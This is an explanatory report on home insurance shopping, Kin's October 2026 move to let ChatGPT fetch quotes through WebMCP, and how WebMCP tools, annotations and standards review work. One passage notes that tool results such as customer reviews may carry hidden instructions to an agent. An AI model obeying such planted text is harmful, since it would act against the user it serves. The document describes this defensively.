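# Kin, ChatGPT and WebMCP: how an AI agent shops for home insurance

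## How is home insurance sold, and what does an AI agent change?

Home insurance is a contract in which a company promises to pay for damage to a house, up to a set amount, in return for regular payments. Americans buy it through licensed agents, on comparison websites or directly from insurers, and some now leave part of the shopping to software. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes steps for a user, such as opening web pages and filling in forms. On 23 October 2026, Kin, a US company that sells home insurance directly to customers, said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, could fetch personalized quotes from Kin's website. The connection uses WebMCP, a proposed way for web pages to offer functions to AI agents. How much an agent can change the way people buy home insurance depends on what a quote contains and how they would otherwise get one.

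### What the buyer is paying for

The carrier is the company that sets the price (the premium), issues the policy and pays the claims. Every home policy covers the structure of the house, according to *Homeowners Insurance*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators. Most policies also cover the contents and the owner's liability for accidents, and many pay for somewhere else to live during repairs. Most mortgage lenders require a policy, so many owners can choose only which one to buy.

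The most common home insurance policy, HO-3, covers the house against every cause of loss except those it excludes, but covers belongings only against the causes it names. The NAIC's *A Shopping Tool for Homeowners Insurance* (2023) describes four other standard forms, some narrower and one broader, so two home insurance policies may cover different things.

The dwelling limit is the most the carrier will pay to repair or rebuild the house. The NAIC advises owners to base it on the cost of rebuilding, which can be well above or below the market value, since the market value includes the land. Carriers usually set the limits for belongings and other items as percentages of the dwelling limit, so setting it too low reduces most of the policy's other coverage too.

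The carrier pays up to the limit, and the amount depends on how the policy values a loss. Replacement cost coverage pays for new materials of similar quality, while actual cash value coverage subtracts depreciation. OPIC's *Residential Property Insurance Shopping Guide*, from the Texas state office that represents insurance consumers, gives the example of a hailstorm that destroys a ten-year-old roof that has lost half its value. A new roof costs $10,000, and the deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays first, is $2,000. With replacement cost coverage, the owner pays $2,000 and the carrier pays $8,000. With actual cash value coverage, the owner pays $7,000 and the carrier pays $3,000.

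Deductibles also cause confusion. A flat deductible is a dollar amount, while a percentage deductible is a share of the dwelling limit, though many buyers think it is a share of the damage. In another of OPIC's examples, hail does $7,000 of damage to a house with $200,000 of coverage. The owner would pay $2,000 with a 1% deductible and $6,000 with a 3% deductible. A 5% deductible would be $10,000, which is more than the damage, so the carrier would pay nothing.

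Percentage deductibles are common in storm-prone areas. *Texas Is Entering Peak Hail Season*, by the consumer group United Policyholders, reports that 2% has become the dominant standard for wind and hail in Texas. On a house with a $400,000 dwelling limit, that is $8,000. In Florida, hurricane deductibles are typically 2, 5 or 10% of the dwelling coverage, and a separate, usually smaller deductible applies to everything else. *Florida's Hurricane Deductible*, by the Florida Department of Financial Services, gives the example of a $200,000 house whose owner pays the first $4,000 of hurricane damage but only the first $1,000 of other damage. A buyer who sees only one of these deductibles in a quote may not know how much they would have to pay after a storm.

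The most important exclusion is flood damage, which standard home policies do not cover, regardless of the dwelling limit. Lenders require flood insurance for houses in official flood zones, but more than 20% of flood claims come from outside those zones, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. On parts of the Texas coast, home policies also exclude wind and hail damage. Owners can fill some gaps with an endorsement, a change to the policy that adds or removes coverage and may change the premium. Kin, for instance, advises Texas homeowners to consider a flood endorsement or a separate flood policy. Some endorsements are mandatory and may remove coverage.

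A person or program that compares policies only by premium can miss a large difference in deductibles. Suppose two carriers offer the same premium for the $400,000 house in Texas, but one has a flat $2,500 hail deductible and the other has a 2% deductible, or $8,000. After a bad hailstorm, the owner would pay $5,500 more under the second policy.

### From the first question to a policy in force

The sale starts with many questions. The NAIC's three-page worksheet covers the year of construction, the living area, the type and age of the roof, the age of the plumbing, wiring and heating, the distance to a fire hydrant, swimming pools, trampolines and the breed of any dog. The carrier may also ask for a date of birth, a Social Security number, marital status, occupation and past claims. Online forms are often shorter. *Compare Home Insurance Quotes Side by Side (2026)*, from the comparison website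 Insurify, mentions bedrooms and bathrooms, the roof, the year of construction, the square footage and any claims in the last three years.

A form can be short partly because the carrier looks up much of the information itself. It may obtain a credit-based insurance score, derived from the applicant's credit record, and a CLUE report, which Farmers' *How to Shop for Homeowners Insurance* describes as a five-year history of claims for a person or property. Carriers may also study aerial images of the house. Rich Johnson of the Insurance Council of Texas, a trade group, says in United Policyholders' *Key questions to ask when shopping for homeowners insurance* (2025) that each carrier assesses risk in its own way. The price therefore depends only partly on the applicant's answers, and different carriers can quote quite different prices for the same answers.

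The carrier then works out the premium. It does not have a free hand in this. In most states a carrier files its rates, and the rules for applying them, with the state insurance department. Some states must approve the filing first, while others let the carrier use the rates at once and review them later. A typical filing starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a series of factors:

premium = base rate × location factor × construction factor × roof factor × claims factor × deductible factor × …

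Carriers differ in the factors they use and in how they combine them, and some add fixed fees at the end. Once the rates are in force, however, two applicants with the same details should get the same price from the same carrier. (Surplus lines carriers, which mostly take on homes that ordinary carriers turn down, are generally exempt from filing.)

The result is a quote, which is a price that a carrier has calculated for a particular customer, home and set of coverage terms. An estimate is an indicative price that the carrier has not calculated for that customer. The industry does not always separate the two terms, and even the NAIC's guide calls quotes "estimates" of the premium. The Texas authorities do distinguish between the two kinds of price. Their HelpInsure website shows sample prices from many carriers, and OPIC warns that a shopper still has to contact a licensed agent or a carrier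 for an exact price. Sample prices help a shopper choose whom to contact, but they cannot reflect individual details such as a claim the owner made two years ago.

Even an exact quote provides no coverage until the carrier, or a licensed agent with authority to act for it, binds the policy, which turns the quote into a contract with a start date. The buyer normally confirms the application, chooses the date and pays, or has the mortgage lender pay from an escrow account. The carrier may inspect or photograph the house before or after binding, and if the roof is older than the application stated, it may change the price or, within limits set by state law, cancel the policy. The Texas Department of Insurance tells homeowners never to drop an old policy until they have the new one or written proof of coverage.

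### Three places to buy

The oldest way to buy home insurance is through an agent, a person or firm licensed by a state to sell insurance. Captive agents sell one carrier's policies, while independent agents sell policies from several. Either kind can help an owner with hard questions, such as how much rebuilding would cost, and can point out that a cheap policy has a 5% wind deductible.

A marketplace is a website that compares and sells policies from several carriers. It is usually a licensed agency, as Insurify is. The shopper fills in one form and sees several prices side by side, though some marketplaces show only estimates and leave the quote to the carrier.

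The third route is direct-to-consumer, where the carrier sells through its own website, app or call center, with no outside licensed agent. Kin works this way. The shopper deals with the company that sets the price, but sees only that company's price. The NAIC recommends getting at least three quotes, which on this route means filling out three forms. Each carrier also makes its own estimate of the rebuilding cost, so the quotes may have different dwelling limits.

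In May 2026, the research firm JD Power reported that customers now buy 47% of all new auto and home policies digitally. The figure appears in *Insurance Websites and Apps Miss Opportunities to Build Customer Engagement* (2026), which announces JD Power's yearly study of insurers' websites and apps, but a footnote attributes it to a different JD Power publication, *Rate Pressure, Customer Retention and Digital Engagement Top Insurance Industry Challenges*. That publication draws on surveys from 2025 and words the finding a little differently, reporting that 47% of policy buyers purchase through digital channels, 35% through agents and 17% through call centers. Neither publication separates home from auto insurance or explains how it classifies purchases on a marketplace's website. The figure is therefore good evidence that buying insurance online is common, but weak evidence about home insurance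 in particular, and it does not measure direct sales.

The 2026 study, based on 11,553 evaluations from January to March, suggests that shoppers find insurers' websites inadequate. Satisfaction with shopping fell 12 points to 523 on a 1,000-point scale. Only a third of shoppers came across a tool that compared prices with other brands, and 28% found no price comparison of any kind. Just 11% had used a chatbot or virtual assistant on an insurer's site while shopping. Their satisfaction was 132 points higher, but the chatbot may not be the reason, since people who try one may differ from people who don't. These assistants also belong to the insurers, unlike a program that works for the shopper and moves between carriers.

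### What an AI agent does on a website

A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent also acts. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses email as an example, where a chatbot helps draft a reply but an agent can read the message, work out an answer and send it.

An AI agent can use web pages made for people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a mode the company has since retired, describes one method. The software takes a screenshot of a browser window, and the model uses the picture to identify what is on the page, then clicks or types. The next screenshot shows whether that worked. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the current version, which has its own browser on a remote computer and can keep working after the user closes the laptop. It is available on most paid plans, and OpenAI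 lists requesting quotes from businesses as an example use.

On a carrier's quote form, the AI agent types in the address, clicks through to the next page and reaches a question about the roof. If the user has already supplied the roof's age, the agent enters it. If not, it should stop and ask, because the form would return a price even if the agent guessed the wrong age. At the end, the agent reads the premium off the screen, along with the deductibles if they are shown. OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before a payment or another step that creates a financial or legal commitment, so the user should still have to approve the purchase of a policy.

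Two newer products handle longer tasks. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and two weeks later it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. OpenAI released a rival, Dots, on 29 September. As Fried (2026) explains in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and it works in the background on its own cloud computer. OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. A home insurance renewal is a similar kind of bill, but looking for a better deal involves answering far more questions.

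Meta says that Muse can also "negotiate" for its user, but home insurance leaves little to negotiate because a carrier with filed rates has to charge the premium those rates produce. An AI agent can lower the premium by finding a discount, raising the deductible, cutting coverage or going to another carrier. It could save the user the most effort by trying other carriers, because it can fill in the same form for each one.

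An AI agent can shop only on websites that let it in. *Agents Promise to Remake the Web* (Weber, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) reports that early users of Instinct, a rival agent from a startup, complained that it kept asking them to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Amazon announced that it would block Muse from shopping on its site. OpenAI warns that a website may refuse ChatGPT's cloud browser even when the same page opens normally for the user. A website that wants such visitors can give ChatGPT functions to call, which OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* calls site tools, so that ChatGPT no longer has to rely only on clicking and typing.

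## What did Kin announce in October 2026?

Kin focuses on states with a high risk of catastrophes such as hurricanes and tornadoes. It made its WebMCP announcement on 23 October 2026, three weeks after saying that AI agents were welcome on its website. The evidence for how well the connection works is a few sentences about Kin's own tests, so the exact wording of its claims matters.

### A carrier without outside agents

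Sean Harper, the chief executive, founded Kin with three partners in 2016. In *Kin surpasses $6 million in auto gross written premium*, Kin (2026) reported on 3 June that it had more than 250,000 home policies in force. It was selling home insurance in 14 states. Ten are in the South: Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama, Tennessee, Georgia, Florida, South Carolina and Virginia. The other four are Missouri, Colorado, Arizona and California. Kin estimates that these states make up half of the potential US market for home insurance.

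Kin entered Oklahoma, the newest of the 14, in April 2026. The state had a record 152 tornadoes in 2024, according to FFNews' *Kin Launches Direct-to-Consumer Home Insurance in Oklahoma*. Harper said that no new home insurer had entered Oklahoma in years and that a few companies controlled most of the market. He argued that insurers had priced homes there on broad assumptions, while Kin looks at "thousands of data points on each property". Using this data helps explain how Kin can give a quote after asking a homeowner very little.

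Kin's business model depends on selling insurance without local agents' offices. *How Kin Is Dismantling the 400,000-Agent Distribution Layer*, which introduces an interview with Harper, puts the number of these offices in the United States at 400,000, compared with 90,000 bank branches. Its profile of Harper describes banks and insurers as "software companies in disguise" that are often not very good at software. Kin says selling without outside agents makes its insurance cheaper and more convenient, but it also means no local agent refers customers to Kin.

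Kin can also sell car insurance to some of its new home insurance customers. It began selling car policies in Texas and Florida in January 2026, and by June it had written more than $6 million in premiums. Customers with both kinds of policy renew more often, and Kin says this raises a customer's long-term value by 65%. This gives Kin a reason to want home insurance shoppers from any source, including an AI agent.

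Kin was already profitable before it started trying to attract AI agents. Recamara (2026), in *Kin posts profitable Q2 growth while insurtech peers still chase breakeven*, contrasted it with Lemonade, another online insurer, which did not expect its first profitable quarter until the end of 2026.

### From Muse to WebMCP

Kin's first announcement about AI agents concerned Meta's Muse. On 23 September 2026, the comparison website Insurify said that it had blocked Muse, in *Insurify Blocks Meta's Muse Agent From Its Insurance Marketplace* (Insurify (2026)). On 30 September, Kin (2026) published *Kin Welcomes AI Insurance Shopping*, which opened by contrasting Kin with the insurers and marketplaces that were moving to block AI shopping agents. Muse can use ordinary web pages, so Kin could admit it just by not blocking it.

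In October 2026, Kin announced that its website now offers functions for AI agents to call. The announcement, *Kin Becomes First U.S. Home Insurer to Enable WebMCP for AI Shopping* (Kin, 2026), presented this as a continuation of the welcome to Muse. Beinsure's *Insurtech Kin enables WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes* (2026), a trade news article from 26 October, reports what Kin said the connection could do.

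Harper argued that people will increasingly hand the tedious work of shopping to AI. He wanted people to be able to ask ChatGPT for help with home insurance, and he wanted to "make it incredibly easy for that AI agent to shop Kin". He also said that Kin would "win the AI shopping experience". These commercial reasons suit a company that has a quarter of a million policies and has to bring in its own customers. Harper did not forecast how many people would shop this way.

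The feature is for people who pay for ChatGPT. Beinsure says it works on ChatGPT's "browser-based platform", which is vague, since OpenAI's help page on site tools covers the ChatGPT desktop app. Everyone else can still get a quote from Kin's website. The feature saves typing but uses Kin's existing quoting process, so the price should be the same either way if the details are the same.

### What the claims cover

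Kin claims only to be the first US home insurer to enable WebMCP, which leaves out marketplaces, car insurers and other ways of connecting to ChatGPT. Plymouth Rock, a carrier in the Northeast, said in August that it was the first US insurer to offer home insurance directly through ChatGPT (Insurance Journal, *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*, 2026). Both claims can be true, because Plymouth Rock's claim was about quotes inside ChatGPT, whatever the technology. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) describes Kin as joining Liberty Mutual and others in selling insurance with the help of AI. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that Kin was first, because an insurer could add WebMCP without announcing it.

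Any website can try WebMCP, which Beinsure calls an "open web standard", but it is still a draft and may change. Kin can use it to reach only the AI agents that support it.

Kin's two test claims are harder to interpret. The company said that Muse could retrieve a quote after asking the homeowner only "a handful of questions". Beinsure describes this as earlier testing that the WebMCP work built on. If Muse was using the ordinary website, its success is evidence that Kin's form is short and that an AI agent can complete it, but not that WebMCP helps. To show that WebMCP helps, Kin would have to run the same AI agent on the same homes with and without it, then compare how often the agent finished, how long it took and how many mistakes it made.

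A small number of questions could also have several explanations. Kin may have looked up the missing details in its property data, Muse may have found them in the user's files and messages, or Muse may have guessed. The first two save the homeowner time and can still lead to a correct quote, but a guess may lead to a wrong one. Suppose an old roof raises the premium on a house from $4,000 to $5,000. An AI agent that wrongly entered a new roof would return the lower price just as quickly, and the homeowner might learn of the error only when Kin inspected the house. A useful accuracy test would compare the AI agent's quote with one the owner got by filling in the form carefully.

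Kin said that in its testing, ChatGPT produced prices in a clear "side-by-side comparison" after few requests for information. That could mean several versions of a Kin policy, perhaps with different deductibles, or Kin's price next to those of other carriers. Beinsure's summary mentions comparing "coverage options", which fits the first reading better. The difference matters to a shopper because the state regulators' association recommends getting three quotes, and three versions of one carrier's policy are no substitute for those.

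If other carriers appeared in the comparison, their prices must have come from somewhere else, because the WebMCP connection on Kin's website supplies only Kin's prices. ChatGPT might have filled in the other carriers' forms or found average premiums in an article. A table that put a quote from Kin beside a state average for a competitor would look like a comparison of offers, but only Kin's figure would be a price the homeowner could get.

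Beinsure also writes that a homeowner can go from a request to a customized quote "ready for purchase" within minutes. This means that the quote is complete enough for the homeowner to buy the policy, not that ChatGPT buys it or that Kin has bound the coverage. Kin's reported claims don't go beyond the quote, whereas Buddy, an insurance technology company, supports quoting, binding and payment through AI agents in an early-access program, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026).

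### What is missing, and what has happened since

Beinsure's account does not name the functions that Kin's pages offer to ChatGPT. There might be one function that takes an address and returns a price, or a series that follows the form page by page. With a single function, Kin's system would have to choose the dwelling limit and deductibles itself, at least at first, while a series could let the homeowner set them through ChatGPT.

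It is also unclear whether ChatGPT receives the deductibles and exclusions along with the price. If it received only the premium, a policy with a 10% hurricane deductible would probably look like a better deal than one with a 2% deductible. On a Florida house insured for $400,000, a 10% deductible is $40,000.

The article also does not specify whether the connection works in all 14 states. Kin's carriers may sell different policies under different rules in different states, and homeowners in the other 36 states cannot buy from Kin. The article's claims about testing omit the number of homes, the share of attempts that failed and any measure of accuracy. It also gives no figures for how many quotes ChatGPT has fetched or how many led to sales. Some of this is understandable on launch day, when a company has no sales to report, but Kin could have described its tests in more detail.

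Kin (2026) announced its next results, for the third quarter, on 10 November in *Kin Sells More Policies Than in Any Quarter in Its History*. The quarter ended on 30 September, the day Kin welcomed Muse and more than three weeks before it announced WebMCP, so the new connection did not contribute to the record sales. Muse had been on the market for about three weeks when the quarter ended and could have accounted for a small part of the sales at most.

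The last quarter of 2026 will be the first in which WebMCP could affect Kin's sales. A rise in total sales would not prove that WebMCP helped, since Kin's recent move into Oklahoma or its car insurance could also bring in home customers. To show WebMCP's effect, Kin would have to report how many buyers came through ChatGPT, and ideally how many of them would not have found Kin otherwise.

PYMNTS reports that by 3 December, two competing marketplaces, Insurify and The Zebra, had also opened to personal AI agents, and Lemonade was preparing to support them. Kin welcomed AI agents while Insurify was blocking Muse, but homeowners can now send their agents to other sites too.

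## How does WebMCP let a web page offer functions to an AI agent?

A web page uses WebMCP to offer functions as tools, each with a name, a description and a defined set of inputs. The agent supplies the inputs and receives the result as text or data. Engineers from Microsoft and Google edit the WebMCP draft. Chrome is testing it on live websites, while Apple's Safari team opposes it.

### Why reading the screen is slow

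Without tools, an AI agent has to work from screenshots and the page's code. The model processes these as tokens, the small units of text or image data that AI companies charge for. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) explains that this method also breaks easily. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the "Continue" button down the page, the agent may click the wrong thing and lose its place.

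nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how much WebMCP helps agents. On 20 August, nekuda set AI agents 49 tasks on eight websites, including an appointment system, an event-ticket site and invoicing software. Five of the ten agent setups used WebMCP tools, and the others worked from screenshots, the page's structure or both. Each setup tried every task at least three times, for 2,352 runs in all. Agents with WebMCP tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the other methods. The median task took 7 or 8 seconds and cost about a cent or less with WebMCP tools, compared with 22 to 45 seconds and 2 to 11 cents with the other methods.

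In one task, which resembled filling out an insurance form, the agent had to book a haircut at the earliest free time and enter the customer's name, email address and phone number. This took 9 to 15 seconds with tools and between 44 seconds and almost three minutes without them.

The gain in reliability is less certain for long tasks. On the four longest, the five WebMCP setups solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and setup, while the other five setups solved 16. All five WebMCP failures were on the same task, so this is weak evidence either way. WebMCP was still far cheaper and faster on these tasks.

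nekuda has a stake in the result. Idan Levin, whose company ran the benchmark, cited it when he argued for WebMCP in a standards review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). The company did publish its raw results, so other people can check them. A bigger limitation is that the test used sites with working tools, so it could not show how agents cope with bad ones. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) gives a reason to worry about that. It compared three other systems that give web agents tools, and found that the tools generally raised the number of tokens used. The increase was largest for the system with a huge library of tools, because the agent had to search through it. An insurer would probably do better with a few simple tools than with dozens.

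Two other figures are weaker evidence. InfoQ quotes a developer who cut token use by about 90%, but this was an early result from testing web apps. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, a discussion group on web technology, repeats a claim that WebMCP reduces computation by about 67%, but doesn't name the test. That figure is close to the 67.6% reduction in tokens that Perera (2025) measured in *webMCP* for a different proposal with almost the same name. Perera's version describes a page's buttons and boxes in a fixed file and has no functions to call, so the result is not evidence about the WebMCP that Kin uses.

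### From registration to result

When the page loads, its JavaScript, the code that runs inside a web page, calls a function named registerTool. According to Chrome's developer guide *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, last updated 16 October), the page supplies a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema, and an "execute" function, which is the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. The input schema defines what information the tool accepts and follows JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. For instance, it can require the year of a roof to be a whole number or limit a deductible to three choices.

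The browser adds the tool to its list for that page and makes the list available to the AI agent. The agent chooses a tool by comparing the names and descriptions with what the user asked for, so a vague description can lead it to choose the wrong one. Chrome also advises keeping descriptions short, with no more than 500 characters for each tool, and keeping each result below 1,500 characters.

The agent then sends its inputs. On 5 March 2026, the group developing WebMCP agreed that the browser should check these inputs against the schema, according to the minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). If they pass, the execute function runs inside the open page and returns a result to the agent.

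The page's own code runs the functions, so the company does not need a second system for AI agents. *WebMCP* (2026), freshman.tech's guide for programmers, demonstrates this with a small electronics shop. The agent's add_to_cart tool calls the same code as the button a human shopper clicks, so the cart on the screen changes while the agent is working. The tool also runs in the user's browser session, so if the user has signed in to the shop, the agent does not need to sign in again.

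A page can remove a tool at any time by triggering a signal it attached when registering the tool. An insurer might remove its quote tool when the customer moves on to payment. Since Chrome 153, removing a tool no longer breaks a call already running. The user or the agent can also cancel a call. Closing the page removes all its tools.

The page can attach four labels, which Chrome calls annotations, to tell the agent what kind of tool it is dealing with:

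- **readOnlyHint** marks a tool that only looks something up and changes nothing.
- **consequentialHint** marks a tool with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
- **untrustedContentHint** warns that the result may contain text the site did not write, such as customer reviews, which could include hidden instructions to the agent.
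- **debugging** marks a tool meant for programmers, which a shopper's agent can ignore. Chrome supports it from version 156.

According to freshman.tech, these labels are only hints, and nothing in WebMCP enforces them. A company could forget to put consequentialHint on a tool that buys a policy, and an agent could ignore the hint even if it was there. The strongest protection is for the company not to offer such a tool. The demonstration shop has a tool that opens the checkout page but none that places an order, so the agent cannot buy anything through WebMCP.

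### An invented quote tool

The following tool is invented and is not Kin's code. It shows how an insurer's page might offer a home quote:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'get_home_quote',
  description: 'Calculate a yearly home insurance premium. ' +
    'Does not buy a policy. Ask the owner for missing details.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      address: { type: 'string' },
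      roof_year: { type: 'integer', minimum: 1900, maximum: 2026 },
      claims_last_5_years: { type: 'integer', minimum: 0 },
      wind_hail_deductible: { type: 'string', enum: ['1%', '2%', '5%'] }
    },
    required: ['address', 'roof_year', 'claims_last_5_years',
      'wind_hail_deductible']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: false },
  execute: async (details) => calculateQuote(details)
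});
```

Suppose a Texas homeowner asks for a quote. The agent calls get_home_quote with the address, a roof from 2014, no claims and a 2% deductible for wind and hail. The page's calculateQuote function, which the ordinary quote form also uses, works out the price and returns this:

```json
{
  "yearly_premium": 4200,
  "dwelling_limit": 400000,
  "belongings_limit": 200000,
  "liability_limit": 300000,
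  "wind_hail_deductible": 8000,
  "other_deductible": 2500,
  "roof_coverage": "actual cash value",
  "main_exclusions": ["flood", "earthquake"],
  "status": "quote only, no coverage in force"
}
```

The agent now has the details a shopper most needs to compare policies. It can tell the owner that the policy costs $4,200 a year, that the owner would pay the first $8,000 of hail damage, and that the carrier would subtract depreciation from a roof claim. If the insurer had designed the tool to return only the premium, the agent would have to look for the other details on the page.

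The schema prevents some mistakes. The browser should reject a call that leaves out the roof or gives its year as 2062. But it would accept 2020 even if the agent had guessed, because 2020 is a possible year. The description includes an instruction to check with the owner, but the agent may not follow it.

The quote tool leaves the readOnlyHint label false because fetching a quote might lead the carrier to save it or order a report on past claims. A separate tool that bought the policy should set consequentialHint to true. A real policy can have pages of exclusions, but Chrome's recommended limit of 1,500 characters leaves room only for a summary, perhaps with a link to the full policy.

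### Forms and embedded pages

WebMCP has a second, declarative version that turns an existing HTML form into a tool, so a company with a simple quote form may not need to write any JavaScript. The programmer adds toolname and tooldescription attributes to the form, and the browser builds the input schema from the form's labels, menus and required fields. In a browser without WebMCP, the form works as before.

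This version also keeps the user in charge by default. The agent fills in the form and leaves it on the screen, and the user can correct the roof's age before pressing the button. If the programmer adds toolautosubmit, the agent's call also submits the form. The JavaScript version can handle the many website actions that don't fit a form, such as filtering a list of results.

When one website displays another's page inside a frame, as a mortgage broker might do with an insurer's quote form, the framed page can register tools only if the outer page grants it permission. Even then, other websites' pages can see or call a tool only if its owner lists their addresses in a setting called exposedTo. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises companies to be careful about whom they list. Both protections depend on the browser, and Cloudflare acknowledges that Kitesurf, its browser for AI agents, implements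 neither.

### How WebMCP differs from an MCP server

WebMCP is named after the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format that servers use to offer tools and data to AI models. An MCP server runs on a company's own computers, and an AI service connects to it over the internet without opening a web page. Other insurers' ChatGPT apps connect this way. WebMCP tools instead run in a web page open in a browser, and exist only while that page stays open.

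Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, divides MCP into three layers: the tools and other things a server offers, the messages that client and server exchange, and the way those messages travel. WebMCP covers only the first layer, and the browser handles the other two. A WebMCP tool therefore looks much like an MCP tool, but an MCP client cannot connect to a company's web page as it would to an MCP server.

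The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft *WebMCP* states that pages using it "can be thought of as" MCP servers. The AI Knowledge Representation group calls this misleading, partly because it could lead security reviewers to look for the wrong dangers. An AI service normally connects to MCP servers that someone has chosen in advance, whereas any website a user visits can register WebMCP tools.

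Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, points out that an agent must already be on a page to learn that the page has tools. WebMCP can therefore make Kin's site easier for ChatGPT to use, but it doesn't make ChatGPT choose Kin's site over a competitor's. If a homeowner asks for quotes without naming a company, ChatGPT still has to find Kin some other way, such as through a web search.

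### From an explainer to a public trial

WebMCP grew partly out of a login problem at Amazon. In early 2025, Alex Nahas, an engineer there, was working with an MCP server that had thousands of tools, but MCP had adopted a login system that few of Amazon's internal services supported. Employees were already signed in to those services in their browsers, so Nahas built a browser extension that let web pages offer tools directly.

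Microsoft was developing a similar idea. In July, Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025) proposed letting web developers define tools as JavaScript functions with descriptions and input schemas. On 28 August 2025, Brosset publicly introduced WebMCP as a joint proposal from Microsoft and Google. The proposal went to the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which is part of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Nahas later joined the group.

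On 10 February 2026, Google opened a preview of WebMCP in Chrome Canary, the browser's experimental edition. A copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* from earlier that month was still labelled "Not Ready For Implementation". An origin trial, which lets websites sign up to use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors for a limited time, runs from Chrome 149 through Chrome 156.

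The interface kept changing while companies were adopting it. Pages first accessed it through window.agent and then through navigator.modelContext. It has since moved to document.modelContext, and Chrome 150 deprecated the previous name, according to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026). In March, the group also dropped a function that could overwrite tools a page had already registered. In September, the newest draft and Chrome still used different formats for passing inputs to a tool, although Chrome's October guide matches the draft. A company that followed a guide from February would have had to rewrite its code by the autumn. Kin announced its tools in late October, after most of these changes.

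Other browsers have been slower. Microsoft helped write the proposal, but Nabors noted in September that Edge users still had to turn WebMCP on in the browser's settings. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shown interest and asked for changes. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the draft's editors, said in October that he was working with Mozilla to gain its support and that Mozilla was preparing an updated position.

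Safari's team formally opposed WebMCP in June. In *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, Grigsby (2026) quotes the team's main argument that if agents struggle with a page, its markup needs fixing. Fixing it would also help people who use screen readers. The WebDX Community Group considers it very unlikely that all the major browsers will adopt WebMCP in its current form, according to its browser-support tracker, *document.modelContext*.

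Apple's refusal to support WebMCP in Safari matters less to Kin because ChatGPT has a built-in browser that supports it. A homeowner can use Safari for everything else and still have ChatGPT call Kin's tools. The refusal would matter more if Apple built its own shopping agent into Safari, because that agent could not use Kin's tools.

### Is adoption outrunning review?

WebMCP is a Draft Community Group Report, written by a W3C community group that anyone can join. It is not a W3C standard, and it is not on the Standards Track, the formal process for becoming one. The group decided only in May 2026 to seek early reviews from W3C's specialists in security, privacy and web architecture. Minutes that W3C (2026) published that month show the group did not yet have a draft threat model, a document that sets out how attackers might abuse a system. By 20 August a draft existed, but the privacy reviewers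 had not responded, and the group was only starting to arrange reviews of accessibility and support for different languages, according to that day's minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

Shopify has already turned on WebMCP tools for every store built with Liquid, its template language, according to its announcement *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. The tools can search a store's catalog, change the cart and go to checkout, and merchants didn't have to install anything. In September, OpenAI, Google Chrome, Cloudflare and others promoted WebMCP to developers with a competition. After the February preview, the AI Knowledge Representation group had warned that Chrome's version might become the real standard whatever the community thought. It said some members of the Web Machine Learning group had learned about WebMCP from the press.

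The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which considers how proposals fit the web as a whole, also worries that the design could lead to a "web for agents" that people can no longer use in the normal way. Users can't see a page's tools, and may not know which ones it has unless they ask the agent. Some TAG members fear that companies will neglect accessible pages once agents no longer need them, and want the version for HTML forms finished before the JavaScript one ships. Safari's team adds that a tool may be no more reliable than a button, because an agent still has to interpret a description in ordinary language. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team as saying that the draft offers "no guarantee" that a tool matches its description.

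Farolino answers security concerns by arguing that AI agents already use websites and can already type private information into the wrong one. He told the TAG in August that getting rid of WebMCP would not solve that problem and that no web interface could solve it alone. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, agreed that the risks already exist but replied that building WebMCP into browsers before anyone has solved them would make them worse. They may both be right, since a tool with clear limits could be safer than an agent clicking around a page, but it also makes agents faster and more common.

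Farolino (2026) asked critics for evidence that better HTML would be enough. He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all chosen tools for similar jobs, and that Apple's Siri controls Mac apps through a comparable system, even though those apps are known for being accessible. Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's tools, added that HTML would need a new element for every action a shop might offer, from showing a product variant to searching its returns policy. Weiss's argument is also strong for insurance, where carriers ask different questions and offer different deductibles.

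Farolino also reported that websites in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools only about 20,000 times. He took this as a sign that developers prefer JavaScript tools. But a page registers its tools again each time it loads, so a busy site can add many registrations to the total. Shopify's stores alone could account for much of it, and their owners did not choose between the two kinds of tool.

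The authors have answered the objections to the design better than the complaint about timing. An origin trial is supposed to let companies try a feature before its design is final, and WebMCP did change during this one. But the changes have mostly been to names and details, and the basic idea of JavaScript tools that only agents can see has stayed the same despite every objection. It will become harder to change as more websites depend on it.

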